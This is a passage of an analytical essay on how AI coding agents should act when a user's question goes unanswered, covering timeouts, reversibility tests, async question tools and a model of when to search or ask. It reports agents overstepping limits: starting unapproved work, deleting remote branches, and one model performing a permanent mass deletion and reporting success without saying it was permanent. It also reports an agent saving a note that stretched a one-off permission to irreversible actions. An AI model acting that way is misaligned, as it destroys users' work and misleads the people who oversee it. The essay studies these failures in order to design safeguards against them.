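*h*(*t*) = [0.8 × (1/2) × e^(−*t*/2) + 0.2 × (1/480) × e^(−*t*/480)] ÷ [0.8 × e^(−*t*/2) + 0.2 × e^(−*t*/480)].

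The numerator is the rate at which replies arrive at *t* minutes, and the denominator is the chance that nobody has replied by then. When the agent asks, *h* is about 0.40 per minute. It falls to 0.13 after five minutes of silence and to 0.015 after ten, when there is only a 3% chance that the user is still there. It never falls below 1/480 per minute, because a user who is away will eventually come back.

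If *w* is 1, *L* is measured in minutes of waiting. If *L* is below about 2.5, the agent should guess immediately. If *L* is 5, it should wait about 3.6 minutes, and if *L* is 60, about 9.8 minutes. If *L* is above 480, *h*(*t*) × *L* is always greater than 1, so the agent should never proceed without an answer.

The last figure agrees with the earlier comparison, in which a lost night balanced a one-in-twenty chance of a $4,000 mistake.

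### How a uniform 60-second limit performs

The table applies the same example to the time limits that Claude Code offers. It adds the average minutes lost by waiting to the average minutes lost by guessing, so lower numbers are better.

| Policy | *L* = 5 | *L* = 60 | *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess immediately | 5 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Guess after 60 seconds | 4.3 | 42 | 686 |
| Guess after 5 minutes | 3.8 | 18 | 266 |
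| Guess after 10 minutes | 4.6 | 16 | 205 |
| Wait for an answer | 98 | 98 | 98 |

A 60-second limit does reasonably well on trivial questions, where it causes far less harm than waiting. This is the case Thariq was trying to fix. On questions of moderate importance, it causes more than twice as much harm as a limit of five or ten minutes, and on serious ones, about seven times as much as waiting. It is the best limit only when *L* is about 2.8, meaning that a guess causes about as much harm as three minutes of delay.

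The limit does badly because 71% of the questions that reach it belong to users who are at their desks and about to reply. With an average reply time of 2 minutes, 61% of the users who are present have not answered after 60 seconds. This fits the complaints from July, when users lost their questions while they were thinking or looking something up.

The result depends heavily on how fast people reply. If those who are present took 20 seconds on average, 95% of them would answer within a minute, and the best limit for *L* = 60 would drop from 9.8 minutes to about 2.2. A minute may therefore be enough for a question like "singular or plural?". But people usually take longest over difficult questions, where a wrong guess is also likely to do more harm, and a uniform limit gives those questions no more time than easy ones.

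The harness can improve on a fixed clock by looking for signs that the user is present. For example, a key press restarts Claude Code's current timer, though the timer cannot detect someone reading on another screen. Users can also say when they are leaving. One person who replied to Thariq tells the agent things like "I'm going to go make dinner" and gives it two hours of work. The agent then doesn't need a timer to detect that the user has left. By the same rule, it should guess immediately if *L* is below about 120, and otherwise wait for the user to return.

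The chance of a reply also depends on the time of day. The example assumes that an absent user is equally likely to return at any minute, which is wrong for someone asleep. A reply in the next ten minutes is very unlikely at 2 am but quite likely at 7:10 am, when an agent with a fixed limit would guess the answer just before the user gave it.

All of this requires an estimate of *L*. In Codex and OpenClaw, the model has to make that estimate if it chooses a limit to suit the question. Judging by the project's code alone, the database agent might reasonably put the expected loss from deleting the old column at a few minutes and set a short timer. If the billing department still needs that column, the estimate is too low by thousands of dollars.

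## The case for going ahead only with actions that can be undone

An agent that can't estimate the loss from a wrong guess can make the simpler check of whether the user could undo its action. A reversible action is one whose effects the user can fully undo with little effort or expense. Under this policy, the agent carries on without an answer and stops only before a step that isn't reversible. The database agent then doesn't need to find out what the billing department reads, as long as the agent deletes nothing.

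The case is strong because waiting wastes the night too. Let *D* again be the cost of waiting until morning and *p* the chance that the guess is wrong, and let *U* be the cost of undoing it. Waiting costs *D* for certain. Going ahead costs nothing if the guess is right. If it is wrong, the user throws away the night's work and pays for the undoing, which comes to *D* + *U* at most. Going ahead is therefore cheaper on average whenever

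*p* × (*D* + *U*) < *D*, or *p* < *D* ÷ (*D* + *U*).

Suppose waiting for the user would lose a night of work worth $200, and undoing a wrong guess would take an hour worth $100. The agent should go ahead unless it is more than two-thirds likely to guess wrong. If the user can undo everything by deleting one folder, the agent should go ahead with almost any guess.

### What developers tell their models

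Anthropic takes roughly this position in its constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. Anthropic writes that stopping for a person can take a lot of time on long autonomous tasks. Claude should look for ways to avoid that delay, such as making its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. It should take special care before destructive actions, because a pause at that point is most likely to be worth the delay.

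Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* turns this into a sample instruction for developers. Under it, Claude may edit files and run tests locally, but should ask before any action that is hard to reverse, affects shared systems or could destroy something. Examples include deleting branches, dropping database tables, pushing code and commenting on other people's work. Anthropic offers the instruction for Claude Opus 4.6, which might otherwise take such actions without asking.

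Claude Code contains a blunter version, which Milco published in *Proceed Without Asking* in July 2026 after a week in which Claude Code kept starting unapproved work. The text tells the model that it is operating autonomously, that the user is not watching and cannot answer, and that a question will block the work. It then instructs, "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking." It says to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope.

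Claude Code adds this instruction to the prompt only in some sessions, under conditions that Milco could not identify. Milco found it in two places in the program file. It was active on Milco's own machine, where Milco had chosen to approve actions manually, but on a work account Claude denied having it.

Anthropic also publishes the text for developers. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* offers an earlier wording for "autonomous pipelines", where usually nobody is watching. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* contains, word for word, the paragraph that Milco found, and recommends it for complex jobs that run while the user does something else. Anthropic says that the opening statement about the user's absence produces much of the effect, and warns that the instruction can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

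*Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a user's early 2026 capture of an older prompt, tells the model that pausing to confirm a risky action does little harm, while an unwanted action can do a lot. If the capture is accurate, Anthropic's advice on destructive actions has hardly changed since then. But the older prompt assumed that a user was close at hand, and a pause does little harm only if someone is there to respond.

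OpenAI was already encouraging its coding agent to act more independently than Anthropic's in February, when nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026) compared the two products. Codex's prompt instructed the model to implement changes and resolve obstacles itself, while Claude Code's warned against surprising the user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's public rules for its models, describes a balance similar to Anthropic's, in which an agent is expected to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

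### Four tests of reversibility

Anthropic's instructions give examples of risky actions but no test for whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if undoing it would be prohibitively expensive.

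In practice, these conditions reduce to four questions: is there a saved earlier state, has anything left the machine, has anyone else relied on the change, and how much time, effort or money would it take to undo?

| Action | Saved earlier state? | Left the machine? | Has anyone relied on it? | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code on a separate branch | Yes | No | No, unless others use the branch | Seconds |
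| Overwriting an uncommitted file | Only if the harness copied it first | No | Rarely | Seconds with a copy; otherwise the user rewrites the file |
| Migrating a live database | Only with a recent backup | Often, since other programs read the data | Yes, once programs write to the new layout | Minutes to days, plus any data added since |
| Sending an email | Irrelevant, since the recipient has it | Yes | Yes, once someone reads it | No undo; at best a correction |
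| Making a purchase | Irrelevant, since the seller has the order | Yes | Yes, the seller | A refund, a fee or the full price |
| Deploying a new version of a website | Usually, the previous version | Yes | Yes, within minutes | Minutes for the code; data and customers' orders may need repair |

If an agent overwrites an uncommitted file without keeping a copy, the user loses the old contents. By most other tests, the overwrite is as harmless as editing on a branch.

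A step that the database agent could safely undo at 11:30 pm may no longer be safe to undo at 3 am, because another user may have added data in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a database table, which the agent could normally undo by dropping the table. They then added a row, as another user might, before dropping it. This left the database looking exactly as it had at the start, but it also deleted the new row.

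Refunds and corrections to mistaken emails are compensation, which reduces the harm but does not restore the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi have a separate class for actions that a later step can compensate for at a limited, known cost. For these, the agent should ask first or stay within a budget the user has approved. They count a message to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy, and would never let an agent send one on its own authority.

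### Branches, snapshots, drafts and dry runs

Developers can make many risky jobs reversible by changing how the agent does them. The most familiar method is to have the agent work on a branch, a separate line of changes in Git, the program most teams use to track versions of their code. The agent can save any number of versions there without affecting the main one, and the user can delete the branch if they dislike the result.

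A harness can also take snapshots before a change, as Claude Code does with files. Snapshots also suit databases and folders of documents, but restoring one can erase later work. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's trials, someone else edited a file after an agent had edited it. Restoring the whole file from the snapshot erased the later edit every time. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the other person's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

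When an agent produces a draft, it prepares the last step and the user takes it. For example, the agent writes an email it can't send, or fills a shopping basket it can't pay for. For an agent that must never make payments, Anthropic advises developers to provide a tool that queues payments for a person to release, and no tool that can move money.

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. The database agent might report that its script would move 40,000 rows and drop one column. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends simulating a whole plan this way so the user can change it before anything happens.

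Drafts and dry runs stop before the irreversible step, so the agent still has to ask the user before finishing the job. Branches and snapshots let the agent finish, but someone has to set them up, and research systems rarely include rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory and state, found some form of it in only 27 of 435 works. Undoing outside effects such as payments was even rarer. For agents that operate desktop applications, *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a preview that marks the steps a rollback can't restore, so that users don't rely on it to reverse everything.

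### The database job without a deletion

The database agent could use most of these methods at 11:20 pm, provided it has permission to copy customer data:

1. It makes a copy of the database and leaves the live one alone.
2. On the copy, it creates the new tables beside the old one and fills them from it. The old table stays as it was, including the disputed column.
3. It changes the project's code on a branch, so that the code reads the new tables, and runs the tests.
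4. It writes the script that would delete the old column, but does not run it.
5. It records what it assumed.

The agent works on a copy of the database because nothing else writes to the copy. If it created the tables in the live database, another program might start using them before morning, and the agent could no longer drop them without losing data.

A useful record includes the agent's assumption, the evidence for it and what to do if it is wrong. Here the agent assumed that the new layout could leave out the column because no code in the project reads it. If another program does read the column, the user has to add a line to the script that fills the new tables.

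Thariq, who added Claude Code's 60-second timer, recommends in Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) that Claude keep a file of implementation notes. If Claude has to depart from the plan, it should choose the conservative option, log the deviation and keep going.

When the user returns at 7:20 am and says that billing needs the column, the agent adds the line and reruns the script. It would have had to rerun the script anyway, because the copy lacks the rows that customers added overnight. The user still decides when to switch the live database over. The agent did nearly all of the work while the user was away, and correcting its wrong assumption takes perhaps ten minutes.

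### When the agent is wrong about what it can undo

The policy fails if the agent treats an irreversible step as reversible. Models sometimes make this mistake even in obvious cases. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions escalated from archiving selected items to a mass deletion. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion without asking and reported success without mentioning that it was permanent. Anthropic has recorded its own agents deleting remote branches and attempting migrations on a live database.

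People can also misjudge what can be undone in subtler cases. Waghmare and Sufi found that Git's documented way to undo a commit, the step that saves a version, restored the files but lost the record of a merge in progress. Sufi also reviewed draft reversibility labels for 148 tools, with an AI system proposing most of the ratings. These ratings put 67 tools in a harder-to-undo class than the draft labels had, and six in an easier one.

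Rare errors of this kind can cancel much of the benefit. Suppose the agent guesses wrong one time in twenty, and one in ten of its supposedly reversible steps is permanent. If a permanent mistake costs $20,000, the average loss is $100, or half the value of the night's work.

The best reply is to take the judgment away from the model. Waghmare and Sufi's software looks up each tool call in a list and treats any call not on the list as irreversible. A developer can also withhold the password to the live database. Some harnesses add an automated reviewer. The one described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* is meant for irreversible, destructive or outside-facing actions.

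If the model does have to judge, where the warning appears matters. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) put models in a game where reading a record could lock a fact they needed to change. Several recent models often read the record anyway. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and the same reminder on every record prevented most of them. The game is artificial, but the result suggests a warning attached to the "drop table" command would work better than a general rule at the top of the prompt.

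Strict rules can also make agents worse at their tasks, however. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) scored each action in simulated customer-service jobs from 0 to 1, according to whether their software could find a way to reverse it, and blocked any action that scored below 0.8. This improved the results of four of six models on airline tasks. The two strongest models did worse on both airline and retail tasks, and overall performance improved in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and task type.

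Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing simulated office and customer-service work, to count how often their policy would have required approval. Of 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request, compared with 118 under a crude rule that requires approval before every change. Careful classification saved almost no interruptions in this kind of work, where a typical job ends in a booking or a message. The policy probably suits coding better, because Git makes so many coding steps reversible.

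### The work of checking

My sums so far have ignored the user's time.

If *R* is the cost of checking choices that the user would otherwise have made, going ahead pays only when *p* × (*D* + *U*) + *R* < *D*. When *R* is $50, going ahead pays only if the agent is wrong less than half the time, down from two-thirds. When *R* is $200 or more, going ahead never pays.

Review is already a bottleneck in some places. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company under a mandate to double its output. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and AI-written ones took 22% longer to go from submission to merging. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), by contrast, found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's across the repositories it studied. But some of those projects merged 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25%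 of their bug fixes without review. If nobody looks at a change before it is merged, the user may discover an agent's wrong guess only after it has become hard to undo.

Users can save time by reviewing the agent's assumptions first, because an agent may change 900 lines overnight but make only four choices the user would care about. Anthropic suggests telling Claude that its final message is the user's first look at the work. The message should open with the outcome, then explain the one or two things Claude needs from the user as if the user had not heard of them before.

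Agents don't reliably tell users which assumptions they acted on. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is acceptable for an agent to act on an unsettled assumption if it tells the user while the action can still be undone. In one of the paper's tests, a user asks to cancel a reservation, and the search displays one match but gives the total as two. When the researchers gave 13 older models a way to undo the action, models that had held back became more willing to act. Yet 11 of the 12 that acted mentioned the doubt in at most half of the runs where they acted. The test did not include the newest Claude and GPT models. Still, developers would be wise to have the harness reject any finished job that lacks a list of assumptions.

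### Later work that depends on the guess

A single edit is easy to undo, but eight hours of work may depend on it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that when steps are irreversible, an early mistake limits every later correction. A reversible guess about the table layout can have a similar effect if the agent writes all its code around that guess.

The formula already allows for this, since it counts the whole night as wasted if a guess is wrong. The agent can reduce the loss by saving a version just before each guess and naming that version in its notes, so that the user can return to the right point and keep everything before it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives agents a tool for returning to an earlier state themselves when they find they have relied on a false assumption, carrying a note on what went wrong. The tool wouldn't help with the old column, because nothing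 the database agent can see would reveal the mistake.

Long absences are harder to deal with. After one night, the agent is probably still the only one using the branch, but after a week colleagues may have built on it, and deleting it would destroy their work too.

### Whether reversibility gives permission

Milco objects that being able to undo an action does not give an agent permission to take it. Milco wrote a standing instruction for Claude, intended to cancel Anthropic's text, that includes the sentence "Reversibility confers no mandate." For example, a user who asked for advice on a table may not want a new one, even if it is easy to remove. This objection would stand even if agents judged reversibility perfectly.

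Anthropic's instruction partly addresses this, because it covers only actions that follow from the original request. The request authorises the action, and reversibility matters only for details that the request left open. But the agent decides what follows from the request, and Milco's complaint was that Claude read requests far too broadly. Zhao and colleagues cite a principle of American agency law that also favours Milco. Under that principle, an agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations is ordinarily not authorised to act on it.

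Milco is right about sessions with the user present. Milco was at the desk even though the prompt told Claude that nobody could answer. The objection is weaker for someone who starts a job at 11 pm and goes to bed, since that person has presumably left some small decisions to the agent. Milco's replacement rule requires Claude to ask the user about every technical decision with more than one defensible answer. Overnight, that would stop the database job over whether table names should be singular or plural.

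Users can settle much of this by saying what the agent may decide while they are away, though an agent may apply even a clear permission too broadly. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told an agent to delete one file without asking first. The agent saved a note for future sessions that this user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". Users who give such permission should limit it to the current task and check any notes the agent saves.

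## The case for working on while the question stays open

An agent that takes only reversible steps still has to guess about the old column before doing any work that depends on the answer. But much of the job often doesn't depend on it, so the agent can put off guessing. The database agent can create new tables for all the other columns, then rewrite and test the code that reads them, without deciding what the billing department needs. Meanwhile, the question stays pending on the user's screen.

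An agent that keeps working while its question is pending finishes sooner than one that stops to wait, because it uses the wait to do work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user takes *T* hours to reply and the agent has *H* hours of such work, this saves *T* or *H* hours, whichever is smaller. For example, an agent with five hours of independent work saves five hours if the user replies after an eight-hour night.

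This gain doesn't put the billing records at risk, because the agent doesn't decide anything about the column. A ten-minute time limit would have forced the agent to choose at 11:30 pm, when it still had five hours of other work to do.

### How Codex can ask and keep working

With an ordinary question tool, the model doesn't run while the question is open. OpenAI has removed this restriction for GPT-6 Astra and later models. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* explains how developers can mark a tool as asynchronous, which lets the model carry on after calling it and receive the result later. One of the examples is a tool for asking the user a question. An application built this way would handle the question about the column as follows:

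1. The model calls the question tool with the text of the question and a label that it makes up, such as "old_column_1".
2. The application shows the question to the user and records which call it belongs to. It sends nothing back to the model yet.
3. The model continues with other tool calls, such as creating tables and running tests.
4. When the user replies, the application includes the answer in its next request to the model, as the result of the original call.
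5. If the model reaches a step that needs the answer before the user has replied, it calls a separate wait tool and gives it the question's label. This call does block.

OpenAI tells developers that the result of the question call should be the user's answer, not a note that the question is on screen.

*Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, describes a new tool in the product's command-line program, request_user_input_async. OpenAI published it in two alpha versions (early test releases) on 1 and 2 September 2026. The tool replaced a simpler one that could send the user only a free-text message. The model can now put several questions in one call and suggest answers to each. Codex immediately tells the model that it has accepted the call, then delivers the user's answers in a later turn. Only the main agent gets the tool, so a subagent with a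 question has to go through the main agent.

Vaughan's *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* says that new questions appear in the terminal as a single collapsed line with a count. The user can open them, move between them, leave a half-written answer as a draft, or skip one. Codex sends an answer only when the user confirms it, so a half-finished set of answers can't be sent automatically, as it could under Claude Code's July timer. Codex also puts the text of the question before the answer so that the model can match the two.

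Some details could still cause trouble overnight. If the user skips a question, the agent receives no reply, but OpenAI advises developers building their own applications to return an explicit no-answer result when a user dismisses a question or it times out, so that the model can decide how to proceed. New questions in Codex also show a countdown, which disappears when the user opens the question. This suggests that an unopened question can expire, in which case the user would still need to be at the desk.

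As of 5 September, Vaughan had found the terminal interface only in alpha versions and knew of no date for a stable release. OpenAI's developer pages give more information about the model than about Codex. *Using GPT-6* notes that GPT-6 Astra tends to ask non-blocking questions by default as it works. But the question tool is not built into OpenAI's programming interface, so each developer has to write it, along with its display and any time limit.

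Headless runs gain little from this. When Codex has no question tool, the model goes back to asking in the ordinary way or leaves the ambiguity in its output. For automated runs, Vaughan suggests telling the agent to choose the most conservative interpretation and mark the place with a comment.

### When the other work runs out

At 4:20 am, the database agent has finished its five hours of independent work and the user is still asleep. It now has the same choices as an agent that asked a blocking question, so working while the question is open only postpones the decision.

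The decision is easier by then, though, because there is less time to lose. Earlier, losing the night would have cost $200, the same as the expected cost of a one-in-twenty chance of a $4,000 mistake. With only three of the eight hours left, waiting costs about $75, so at the same odds it is cheaper than guessing whenever a wrong deletion would cost more than $1,500. An agent that keeps working can therefore be more cautious about the question itself. It should also not fill the remaining hours with changes nobody requested, since the user has to review them all.

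OpenAI points out that an asynchronous call doesn't hold the model's response open until the user replies. To keep the question open after the model stops, the application must therefore store the conversation and resume it when the reply arrives, much as Claude Code does with a deferred call.

### When the answer contradicts finished work

The agent has to judge which work doesn't depend on the user's answer, and it can be wrong. Suppose it gives every customer a new number overnight, and at 7:20 am the user replies that billing needs the column and uses it to match customers by their old numbers. Some of the work the agent thought was independent is now wrong. Users often include more in a reply than the question asked for, so the agent can't fully predict what the reply will affect.

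OpenAI's interface lets users send corrections while GPT-6 is working. According to OpenAI, it keeps the completed work and adds the correction to what the model sees next. The interface doesn't undo anything, so the model has to find the finished parts that conflict with the correction and redo them. This is much easier if the model saved a version when it posted the question and noted what it has changed since.

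Discarding work also loses less than it seems to, because an agent that had waited would have produced nothing in the same hours. The user loses the computing cost and the time spent finding and removing the faulty parts, but keeps the rest. Working on is worse than waiting only if the cleanup takes more effort than the remaining work is worth, which is most likely when nobody notices the conflict until later.

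Vaughan recommends a blocking question for any decision that controls the whole next step. If the user hasn't said which database to restructure, the agent can do very little without an answer, and if it went ahead anyway, it would probably produce a lot of work that has to be thrown away.

### When to search and when to ask

The database agent could also search for the answer on its own, for example in old design documents or in logs of which programs read the table. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) works out mathematically how an agent should choose between searching, working and asking.

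The running example is a procurement manager with several agents, each handling one purchase. An agent doesn't know the longest delivery time the manager would accept, which may or may not be in the records of earlier orders. In each period, the agent can search the records once, do one unit of independent work such as comparing prices, or wait. It can also submit one question per task. The manager is available in each period with probability *a* and answers at most one question per period. A task is complete once the agent has finished the independent work and knows the manager's limit on delivery time.

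The model has four costs:

- *w*, for each period in which a task is unfinished;
- *c*, for each search;
- *κ*, for each question submitted, because the notification interrupts the person;
- *η*, for each answer, because it takes up the person's time.

An agent can keep searching for an answer after it asks the user a question. If it finds the answer before the user replies, it withdraws the question. The user has still been interrupted (*κ*) but no longer needs to reply (*η*).

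Let *p* be the probability that the answer is in the records at all, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *p* × *α* × (1 − *α*)^*k* ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* × (1 − *α*)^*k*).

The numerator is the chance that the answer is in the records, that *k* searches missed it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that *k* searches fail for any reason. With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the chance of success is 0.30 for the first search, 0.21 for the second and 0.14 for the third. The chance falls because each failure is evidence that nobody wrote the answer down. After three failures, the chance that the answer is in the records drops from 60% to 16%.

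For an agent with no independent work left, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy needs only a count of failed searches and two thresholds. One is the number of failures after which the agent should ask. The other is the number after which it should stop searching while its question is pending. If the person is unavailable, another search is worth its cost as long as

*q*(*k*) × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*.

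A successful search saves the person the trouble of answering, *η*, and avoids an average wait of 1/*a* periods, at a loss of *w* per period.

Suppose *w* and *η* are 1, *c* is 0.1, the person is available half the time, and *p* and *α* are unchanged. An agent waiting for a reply should keep searching until five searches have failed. When it should ask depends on how disruptive the interruption is, measured by *κ*. If *κ* is 1.5 or less, it should ask immediately and search while it waits. If *κ* is 8, it should ask after three failed searches, and if *κ* is 60, after six. In the last case, the agent searches longer before asking than it would afterwards, because finding the answer first avoids the interruption.

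Overnight, an agent should search a little longer. If a period lasts half an hour and the average wait is eight hours, *a* is 1/16. By the same formula, the agent then stops after seven failures instead of five. The difference is small because the chance of success roughly halves with each further failure.

### Why more independent work can mean asking sooner

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with plenty of other work to do should sometimes ask its question earlier than an agent with none.

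Suppose that *w*, *κ* and *η* are all 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and a single search is enough to find it if so. The agent can search first and ask only if that fails, or it can ask immediately and search only if the person turns out to be unavailable. The expected total costs in their model are:

| Independent work left | Search first | Ask first |
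|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work can search for the answer to its question without delaying anything, and if the search succeeds, it doesn't have to interrupt the person. If the agent still has a unit of work to do, searching delays that work, but the person can answer while the agent does it. With that extra unit, the chance that the person will have to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

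The margin is small, and with these costs the reversal happens only when *p* is between 0.42 and 0.525. But when Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, another unit of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

OpenAI gives developers nearly the opposite advice. Its suggested prompt tells the model to finish the work it is already authorized to do before asking clarifying questions, so that the user can approve a concrete result. This is good advice for a blocking question, and for permission to deploy something, since the user can judge a finished change better than a proposed one. It is bad advice for a pending question about a missing fact. If the agent notices at 10:50 pm that it doesn't know what the column is for, it should ask right away, while the user is still at the desk, and do the other work after that.

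Letting an agent withdraw a question also encourages it to ask earlier. In some interfaces, an agent that asks has to stop looking for the answer. With one unit of work and the same costs as before, such an agent does best to search first, at a total cost of 3.60. If it can search while the question is pending and withdraw the question, asking first lowers the total to 3.55. Faster completion saves 0.75 and fewer searches save 0.05, while extra notifications add 0.50 and extra answers from the person add 0.25. In the wider set of cases, withdrawal always lowered the cost, and in 19% to 40% of them it also raised the number of answers.

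A low number of questions is therefore a poor sign that an agent uses its user's time well. However, withdrawing a question saves the user time only if the harness shows that it has been withdrawn. Otherwise, someone who comes back to three questions may spend time on one that the agent has since answered for itself.

### Several agents and one person

Wang and colleagues give an example of two Codex agents that need the same person at once. The first is writing a program that reports each day's sales, and needs the time zone in which the day ends. The second is working on an online checkout, and needs a decision on whether customers may use a coupon on top of a loyalty discount. While the person answers one, the other has to wait. Wang and colleagues also cite research at Anthropic, where employees have built tools to sort through competing requests from their agents.

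The best order for answering questions depends on which other tasks are waiting. Wang and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no score based on how urgent a question's task is and how likely the agent is to find the answer alone will always rank the questions correctly.

They show this with three tasks whose agents have no independent work left. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and has a 75% chance that a search finds its answer. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can settle it. The person is always available but answers one question per period. The expected total cost depends on which question the person answers first:

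| Tasks waiting | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the person should answer A first because it is urgent. Adding C reverses that order, although neither A nor B has changed. Answering A first will probably leave both B and C still needing an answer. If the person instead answers B while A's agent searches, that agent will probably find the answer itself, which leaves the person free to answer C.

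Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus* also treats attention as scarce. It proposes that an agent weigh the benefit of an interruption against the disruption it would cause, given what the developer is doing at that moment. The agent would then notify the developer, ask a question, prepare a draft or stay silent. The disruption therefore depends on the developer's state, whereas κ in the model of Wang and colleagues is the same at any time of day.

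### The Pairwise Coordination Policy

A computer can find the best decisions for a few tasks by working through every possible situation, but the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP), which solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, then combines the results.

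Let *V*ᵢ be the lowest expected cost of task *i* if it had a person to itself, and *V*ᵢⱼ the lowest cost of tasks *i* and *j* if they share one. The difference,

Δᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢⱼ − *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ,

is what the two tasks lose by sharing. For example, if the person is available half the time, and two tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1 both need an answer and have no other work, the person should answer the costlier one first. The other then waits an extra two periods on average, so Δ is 2.

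PCP estimates the future cost of all the tasks by adding up every *V*ᵢ and every Δᵢⱼ. In each period, it picks the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. This needs a central controller that can see every agent's situation and hold back one agent's question to benefit another.

The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack their answer. If no further search can succeed, the person has to settle everything, and the policy is within a factor of two of the optimum. Wang and colleagues have no such general guarantee for cases where searching can still help. They offer a test that can certify the result in a particular case, but it takes about as much computing as finding the exact optimum.

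They compared PCP with simpler policies on 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks. The cases varied in the amount of independent work, how often the person was available, the chance of finding an answer and the cost of a search. The singleton policy uses the same calculation as PCP but leaves out the cost of sharing the person among tasks. "Always Ask" never searches. "Search Once Then Ask" finishes the independent work, then searches, and asks only if the search fails.

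| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Singleton | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always Ask | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search Once Then Ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Ask in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

PCP's average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of the three simple rules. For a handful of agents, most of this reduction comes from weighing searches against questions, since the singleton policy is already close to the optimum. Sharing matters more in larger groups. In simulations, PCP's cost reduction relative to the singleton policy grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

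These figures don't measure the benefit of working on, because none of the policies leaves an agent idle when it has independent work to do. A formula in the paper's appendix can be used to calculate it. Suppose only the person can settle a task, the person is available a fraction *a* of the time, and the agent has *x* units of work left. If the agent asks immediately and works on, the task takes *x* + (1 − *a*)^*x*/*a* periods on average. If it stops until the person answers, the task takes *x* + 1/*a*. With four units of work and a person who is available a quarter of the time, working on reduces the average from 8 periods to 5.3, a saving of about a third.

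### A test with real agents

Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, called through Codex. Each agent had four suppliers to choose from and had to pick the cheapest one that could deliver within a time limit it didn't know. Without knowing the limit, it could still find each supplier's current quote in a list that included old ones, then calculate each supplier's full cost. A search returned six documents. If the search succeeded, one of them contained the time limit and the others were decoys, such as drafts and requirements for other purchases. A script played the person and always gave the right answer.

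The researchers used groups of four tasks, with a 30% chance that the answer was in the records and an 80% chance that a search would find it if so. They ran ten groups in each of four settings. The average costs were:

| Person available | Cost of a search | PCP | Singleton | Always Ask | Search Once Then Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
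| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Coordination helped most when the person was rarely available and each search carried a high penalty (1.5). The singleton policy never searched in that setting, because a 24% chance of success didn't justify the penalty for a single agent. PCP searched 3.6 times per group and asked three questions instead of four, since each successful search also freed the person to answer another agent's question. Its average saving over the singleton policy was 11.2%, with a standard deviation of 27.2%. Ten groups are too few to establish a saving that varies so much, but the average is close to the mathematical model's prediction of 9.4%.

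The agents made no mistakes, choosing the right supplier in all 640 tasks, recognising all 91 successful searches and rejecting all 276 sets of documents that lacked the answer. These results are little evidence of how well agents would manage pending questions on their own, because the policies determined when to search, work or ask. The researchers had also already separated the independent work from the rest, which an agent restructuring a database has to do itself.

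### A person who is asleep

The model fits office hours better than overnight runs. It assumes that the person is equally likely to be available in every period, regardless of whether they were available in the previous one, so every question eventually gets an answer. Someone who goes to bed at 11 pm is unavailable for hours and then may answer ten questions over breakfast. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people check in for a while and answer several questions together. For a user like this, the order of the questions matters less than having all of them ready by 7:20 am, along with the finished work that didn't depend on the answers.

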